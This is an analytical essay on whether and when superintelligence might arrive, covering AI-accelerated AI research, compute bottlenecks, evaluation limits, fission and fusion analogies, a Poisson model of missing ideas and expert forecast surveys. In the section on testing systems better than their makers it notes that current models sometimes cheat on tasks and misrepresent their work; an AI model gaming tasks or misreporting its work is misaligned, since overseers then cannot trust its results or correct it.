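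These numbers measure activity, and a longer program isn't necessarily a better one. Measurements of how much faster people work are less impressive. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers, who took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. In METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, people reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's staff estimated a gain of about 4 times in April 2026. AI tools have improved a lot since the trial, but its result is a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed.

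Anthropic also measures the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to Chan and colleagues. This is closer to the evidence the argument requires, though Anthropic is judging its own work.

Tests of research engineering give mixed results. In early 2025, AI systems beat human experts on some tasks with a two-hour limit, but the experts did better when both had more time. By spring 2026, leading models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for optimisation problems, such as making a program run faster. They still failed most of the complex debugging problems. In September, GPT-6 failed some research debugging tasks that experienced people at OpenAI can solve in hours or days.

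Cunningham and colleagues used such evidence to estimate whether the software loop can already sustain itself. They measured ability with Epoch's general index, on which a one-point gain takes roughly 15% more software efficiency. If r is 1, that efficiency gain takes about 15% more research effort, so an extra point sustains the loop only if it makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. If the models made researchers four times as productive over that period, each point added about 9%. Reaching 15% per point would have required a more than ninefold increase in productivity.

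By this calculation, AI is speeding up its own development, but not enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough and think the gain from each point is rising. The fourfold figure is probably too high, which strengthens their conclusion about the recent past.

### Choosing what to try

Faster programming speeds up research only to a limited extent if people still have to decide which experiments are worth running. If programming takes 40% of a researcher's time, doing it instantly makes the researcher about 1.7 times as fast.

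Anthropic has tested this kind of judgement separately by comparing the decisions that Claude and human researchers made during AI research projects. Models from 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Other researchers have found that AI can sometimes predict better than experts which ideas will work. One automated system thought of ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference.

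These results suggest that AI can do more than carry out other people's plans. But choosing a good next step in an existing project is easier than spotting a neglected approach that will succeed after years of work. There are also few examples of such approaches to test a model on.

The difference matters because most calculations of r treat better software as more researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could do the work of 2 million to 200 million researchers if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that this way of counting implausibly implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT models.

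The same point can also support the case for an intelligence explosion. If one brilliant researcher is worth more than any number of mediocre ones, making AI more capable could speed up research by more than we would estimate from counting researchers.

### Ideas get harder to find

In a 2020 paper, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that it took 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the density of computer chips as it had in the early 1970s. They found similar trends in farming and medicine. If AI research follows the same pattern, a growing number of AI systems doing research might produce no more progress than human researchers do now.

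However, r already accounts for this effect, and chips are an encouraging example. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled just over four times. That makes r about 5, although the effort included equipment as well as people. Progress stayed steady because research effort grew by only about 7% a year, whereas in the software loop, effort grows as fast as the software improves.

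A better version of the objection is that r might fall as research continues. AI may quickly use up the improvements that are easy to find by trial and error, and then face problems that need new ideas. Estimates from past growth can't rule this out.

### Experiments need computing

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model. If the number of chips stayed fixed, a million extra AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

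In one calculation, Ho and Whitfill give computing a weight of about two-thirds in research and labour the other third. Doubling the AI workforce would then raise total research effort by only 26%. These weights cut the effective value of r to about a third, which puts it below 1, so progress would slow over time. With the same weights, a fourfold gain in researchers' productivity would make progress only 1.6 times as fast.

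Another common formula limits the gain. One version of it, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, implies that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. That limit might prevent endless acceleration, but ten years of progress would still take only four months.

Nobody knows which formula is right. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In their first model, researchers could largely make up for a shortage of computing power. In their second, which assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, researchers couldn't do this. More efficient software reduces the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size, but under the second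 assumption the experiments also keep getting bigger.

AI researchers might learn to predict the behaviour of large models from small ones, as scaling laws already allow in part. They could also choose their experiments better, or find mistakes by reading code before anyone runs it. Companies could settle much of this dispute by giving some research teams extra people and others extra computing power and comparing the results, but they have published no such experiment.

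### Testing a system that is better than its makers

To improve an AI system, researchers need to know which changes make it better. Suppose AI researchers propose 1,000 changes, of which ten help. If a test passes all ten and 5% of the rest, it will approve about 60 changes, and only one in six will be an improvement. If the test has a consistent bias, repeating this process may produce systems that get better at passing the test without getting better at anything else. Chan and colleagues note that current models sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, which makes this problem harder to prevent.

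This problem gets worse above human level. Experts can grade an exam they could pass themselves, but they may be unable to tell which of two superhuman plans for an economy is better. Ord points out that there is also no agreed measure of intelligence to use instead.

Some improvements are easy to measure at any level of ability. If a change lets a model get the same scores with half the computation, people can measure the gain without having to judge superhuman work. A proof checker works as well on proofs that no human could have found, and a chess program can be tested against its predecessor. People can often judge a result even when they couldn't have produced it, as when a new battery lasts longer, but results like that can take years to arrive.

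Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect any acceleration to come first in work that computers can check. They also show that the gains from improving only one part of AI research are limited. If training involves two processes that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them, the total computation can never fall by more than half.

Rapid progress in work that is easy to check could still help in other areas. For example, an AI system that is very good at optimising training might discover how to learn from much less data, and then do better in fields where data is scarce.

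### Can an open-ended search be a known route?

Someone who doesn't know the combination to a three-digit lock still has a known route to opening it, because one of the 1,000 possible combinations must work. Similarly, a search can be a known route even if nobody can say in advance what it will find, as long as people have the resources to complete it and good reason to think it will succeed.

Hutter's AIXItl, which searches through every short program, has a proof behind it but needs far too much computation to run. Companies have started on recursive self-improvement, but no proof or track record shows that it leads to superintelligence. The human brain is evidence that there is something to find, such as a way to learn from little data, but it doesn't show that AI systems doing research will find it by starting from today's models.

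Even an r well above 1 wouldn't show that AI systems could find the missing steps, because r measures how quickly researchers make software more efficient. Suppose human researchers would need 20 years to discover a missing ingredient. AI that made their research five times as fast would reduce this to four years. But if they were pursuing an approach that couldn't work, the speedup would only make them reach the point of failure sooner.

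In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human help. AI development could then continue without people, but the successor might be only slightly better. More direct evidence that AI can find the missing steps would be AI systems overcoming a weakness that human researchers have failed to fix, such as catastrophic forgetting, without being told where to look. AI that had already reached expert level in every field might not need such a discovery to become superintelligent, since running more copies might be enough.

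## What should a forecaster infer from possibility and from the state of the routes?

Physics appears to permit superintelligence, but nobody knows how to build it. Whether it will be built also depends on whether people will pay for it and choose to build it. The lack of a known route doesn't mean it is far off, because someone might find a missing step quickly.

### From possible to probable

Many things that are possible don't get done. Twelve astronauts walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, and nobody has since, mainly because governments didn't want to pay for more landings. Chinese researchers announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys, so cloning a person is probably feasible, but many countries forbid it and there is no confirmed case.

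AI Impacts argues that superhuman AI is different because the incentives to build it are so large. Machines that did most human work better or more cheaply would be worth at least as much as the global labour market, and their makers could probably keep a substantial part of that value, as software companies do now. AI Impacts therefore thinks people will probably build superhuman AI if they can. It considers its claim about incentives relatively uncertain, because social or legal consequences could cancel out the profits.

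In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The same month, Axios' *First look* (2026) described a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040. A forecaster has to judge whether efforts to slow AI development will succeed, and can't do that from the laws of physics.

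AI Impacts' conclusion also doesn't include a date. If an invention has a 1% chance of arriving each year, it has a 63% chance of arriving within a century but only a 10% chance within the next decade. So someone can consistently believe that superintelligence will come eventually and that it won't come soon.

### Nuclear fission

By 1933 physicists had known for 30 years that atoms contain enormous amounts of energy, because radium gives off heat year after year. On September 11 of that year Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He was thinking of the method he knew, firing charged particles at nuclei. Nearly all the particles missed, so the process used far more energy than it released.

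The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and soon thought of a way round the problem. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before. It has no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel it. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could cause two more reactions, then four, then eight. Szilard applied for a patent on this chain reaction in 1934, but he didn't know which element would work.

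He looked for one for several years without success. On December 21, 1938, he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held the patent, saying there no longer seemed to be any need to maintain it. That same week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann concluded that uranium bombarded with neutrons had produced barium, whose atoms are a little over half as heavy. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the uranium nucleus had split. By the spring of 1939 several teams, including Szilard's, had found that each split releases extra neutrons. Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor in Chicago on December 2, 1942.

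In early December 1938, nobody knew how to get power from atoms, yet the first reactor was only four years away. Even experts had trouble seeing how close they were. Fermi bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and must have split some of it without realising. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but few physicists paid attention.

The war helped a great deal because it led the US government to spend about $2 billion on the atomic bomb project. The Chicago reactor produced only about half a watt at first, and the first nuclear power station to supply an electricity grid opened in 1954, more than 15 years after the discovery of fission.

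### Two longer waits

Fusion has taken much longer. Rutherford's laboratory fused nuclei of heavy hydrogen in 1934. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. More than 70 years later, there is still no fusion power station.

The physics explains much of the difference. Neutrons can enter a uranium nucleus at room temperature, so Fermi's team could build a reactor by stacking uranium and graphite. The nuclei in a fusion reactor repel one another, so they join only when the fuel is extremely hot.

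Artificial diamonds took even longer than fusion has so far. In 1797 the chemist Smithson Tennant showed that diamond is pure carbon. Chemists then knew that diamonds formed in nature, had plenty of carbon, and could expect to get rich by making them. Several announced success in the 19th century, but nobody could reliably repeat their results. A Swedish company made diamonds in 1953 but kept its work secret, and General Electric announced its own method in 1955. Both needed presses that could hold extreme pressure and heat at the same time, which no 19th-century chemist had.

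### What a few cases can show

The single case of fission is enough to show that something nobody knows how to build can be only four years away. Likewise, the history of synthetic diamonds shows that a natural example, cheap materials and a strong motive don't guarantee quick success.

We can't estimate from these cases how often either outcome occurs. People still quote Rutherford because events proved him wrong so soon, and they have less reason to remember a sceptic who was right about a dead end. Optimists have made bad predictions too. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. To estimate how often technologies arrive quickly, a researcher would have to list many of them before knowing how they turned out.

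The length of the wait also depends on when we start counting. The first reactor came four years after the discovery of fission, nine years after Rutherford's speech and 39 years after Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde measured the heat from radium.

A forecaster may learn more by asking what kind of thing is missing. Before the discovery of fission, physicists already had uranium but lacked one fact about it. Superintelligence could be similar if all it needs is a better training method, because developers could try the method on existing chips within months. If it needs years of physical experiments or a new kind of hardware, the slow development of synthetic diamonds is a better comparison.

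### A model of missing ideas

A simple model shows how much the answer depends on a few assumptions. Suppose superintelligence requires k more ideas, which researchers find one after another at an average rate of h ideas a year. If the discoveries come at random, the chance of having all k within T years follows the Poisson formula, which also describes the clicks of a Geiger counter:

P = 1 − e^(−hT) × [1 + hT + (hT)²/2! + … + (hT)^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

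The part after the minus sign is the chance that researchers find fewer than k ideas in that time. With one missing idea, the formula reduces to 1 − e^(−hT). The table uses a period of 20 years and a starting rate of 0.05 ideas per year, or one every 20 years on average.

| Missing ideas | Chance at the starting rate | Research twice as fast | Research ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 86% | Over 99.9% |
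| 2 | 26% | 59% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 | 8% | 32% | 99.7% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 5% | 97% |

This is an illustration and not a forecast, because nobody knows how many ideas are missing or how fast researchers will find them.

The speed of research matters most here. At the starting rate, the chance of finding all the missing ideas within 20 years depends heavily on how many there are, but when research is ten times as fast, even five are likely to be found in that time. If the speed-up began only after 15 years, the chance of finding three ideas would still be 63%.

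If a forecaster believes that three ideas are missing and that there is a 30% chance of a tenfold speed-up in research throughout, the overall chance is about 36%. The possible speed-up accounts for 30 of those percentage points. Two people who agree about what today's AI lacks can therefore give very different forecasts if they disagree about whether AI will accelerate research.

A tenfold speed-up throughout is a demanding assumption, because experiments take time. If waiting for them took half the time spent on each idea, speeding up the rest could at most double the rate, and the chance of finding three ideas would be at most 32%.

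The 8% figure also assumes that researchers can't find one idea until they have the one before it. If they could look for all three at once, and each had its own rate of 0.05, the chance of finding all three would be 0.63³, or 25%.

The model also assumes that the missing ideas exist and that research will find them. It leaves out the time needed to turn them into a working system, which was about four years for the first nuclear reactor.

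### Estimating the rate from past breakthroughs

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, don't claim to know how many ideas are missing. In *But aren’t there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, they write that small changes to current techniques might be enough. Alternatively, they write, AI might need more insights like those behind AlexNet, which transformed image recognition in 2012; AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which mastered Go and other board games from 2016; and the language models that led from GPT-3 in 2020 to ChatGPT. They expect researchers to overcome any remaining obstacles, since the field has done so before and is now much larger. By their figures, major AI conferences are nine to ten times as large as in 2012.

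We can use their examples to estimate the rate in the model. Three advances in the eight years from 2012 to 2020 is about 0.38 a year, which gives a 98% chance of finding three more within 20 years. If we instead divide the same three advances by the 70 years since AI became a research field in 1956, the rate is 0.043 a year and the chance is about 6%. The first rate is probably too high, because it starts with a breakthrough and covers an unusually productive period. The second is probably too low, because it leaves out earlier ideas such as backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting a network's parameters. The historical record therefore does little to narrow the range between 6% and 98%.

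The list also includes only obstacles that researchers have overcome, so it can't show that every remaining problem will be as easy. Psychologists described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, and nobody has fully solved it. Still, Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a present weakness doesn't mean success is decades away. They point out that AI systems struggled to talk coherently in 2019.

### Combining several uncertain routes

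Superintelligence needs only one route to work, so several routes that are each unlikely to succeed can together give a good chance. If four routes each have a 20% chance of success within some period, and their chances are independent, the probability that all four fail is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, and the probability that at least one succeeds is about 59%.

The routes to superintelligence aren't independent. Genewein and colleagues discuss obstacles that could slow progress along their pathways, and some routes share the same ones. Scaling and recursive self-improvement, for example, both need huge numbers of advanced chips, so a war that stopped chip production would set both back. A lasting fall in investment or an international ban on large training runs would also slow both.

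Suppose all four routes depend on overcoming a shared obstacle, and there is a 40% chance that people will overcome it. If they do, each route has a 50% chance of working, and otherwise all of them fail. Each route still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls from 59% to 37.5%. If the four routes always succeeded or failed together, that chance would be 20%.

| How the four routes are related | Chance that at least one works |
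|---|---|
| Independent | 59% |
| One shared obstacle | 37.5% |
| All succeed or fail together | 20% |

A route with different requirements adds more to the total probability than another version of the same approach. Brain emulation needs better microscopes and neuroscience, neither of which language models require. If it had a 5% chance, independent of the other routes, it would raise the 37.5% to about 41%. But like language models, it also needs a lot of computing, so the true gain would be smaller.

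AI systems that were excellent researchers could also speed up work on all the routes, so a forecaster who raises the estimate for AI-driven research should raise the estimates for the others as well.

### Routes that would work at some price

In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra tried to forecast when transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's, would arrive, despite uncertainty about which method would produce it. Cotra estimated how much computation several approaches might need, from about 10^24 FLOP for a human lifetime of learning to about 10^41 FLOP for rerunning evolution, with various ways of training neural networks in between. Cotra then estimated when someone could afford each amount, given better chips, better algorithms and more spending. The median date was about 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved it to about 2040.

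If repeating evolution in a computer would work, the evolution figure is an upper bound on the computation required. Any more efficient method would bring the date forward. A forecaster can therefore infer something about timing without knowing what that method is.

The bound holds only if simulating evolution would work. Evolution may have produced intelligence by luck, and the simulated animals may need a much more detailed world than Cotra's figure allows for. Cotra assigned a 10% probability to none of the listed amounts of compute being enough.

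The training run for GPT-6 Astra used a little under 10^27 FLOP, by the estimate given earlier. Effective compute would take about 14 years to grow from there to 10^41 FLOP at the recent rate of tenfold a year, or about 28 years at roughly threefold a year. These periods are only a rough guide, because better algorithms for training language models may not reduce the compute needed to simulate evolution.

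Developers have already passed the lifetime figure, at the other end of Cotra's range. OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, with an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, 20 times the lifetime figure, and it didn't match a person across most kinds of work. Evidently, using as much computation as a brain isn't enough without a method that uses it as well as a brain does.

### What forecasters expect

Most surveys ask about human-level AI, not superintelligence, and the wording of the question can shift the answer by decades. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats this gap of about 69 years as a framing effect. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the result of a similar survey a year before.

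AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which covers a later survey round in 2024, sums up the respondents' views as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more recent answers, from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, does at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks better than a 90th-percentile professional, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median forecast for the year was 2050. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

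The experts gave 2050 as the date by which AGI is 50% likely, assuming it arrives this century. Given an 80% chance that it does, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. By the same method, the chance is about 20% by 2039 and reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

Users of the forecasting site Metaculus predict much earlier dates. In February 2026, their average forecast was a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Their definition of AGI includes robotic skills, which makes it harder to meet, but it doesn't require long independent projects or new scientific insights. Metaculus users also seem unusually interested in AI, which may bias their forecasts.

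The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group that wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 10, 2026) predicted that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. It gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

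| Forecasters | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| Metaculus users, February 2026 | AGI, including robotic skills | 50% by 2033 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | About 40% by 2050 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

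None of these events meets DeepMind's definition of superintelligence. The last comes closest, because a system better than every top expert might meet it with many copies running.

Lifland and colleagues changed their minds mainly because of a report by METR, a testing organisation. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%.

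They also tried several simpler methods, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because many of them rely on the same few measurements, including Anthropic's reports about its own work. An error in those measurements would shift several of the dates together. The methods also extend recent trends, so they would miss an obstacle that faster research couldn't overcome. The forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so anyone who thinks governments or companies might impose one should expect later dates.

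Belief in early dates has spread beyond AI companies and forecasting groups. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most respondents expect AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon afterwards. Their expectations may affect what governments do, but they add little technical evidence, since many of them probably rely on the same public forecasts as everyone else.

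### How much a good record is worth

Recent forecasts have mostly been too cautious. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated the progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

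The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had a similar experience. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

These results are a good reason to give some weight to early dates, especially for work like programming where progress has been fast. They are weaker evidence about superintelligence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group whose median predictions for tests of AI research skills were mostly accurate. Half of them expected human-level AI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. People can often predict next year's test scores by extending a trend, but being able to do this doesn't mean they know whether human-level AI needs an idea nobody has had yet.
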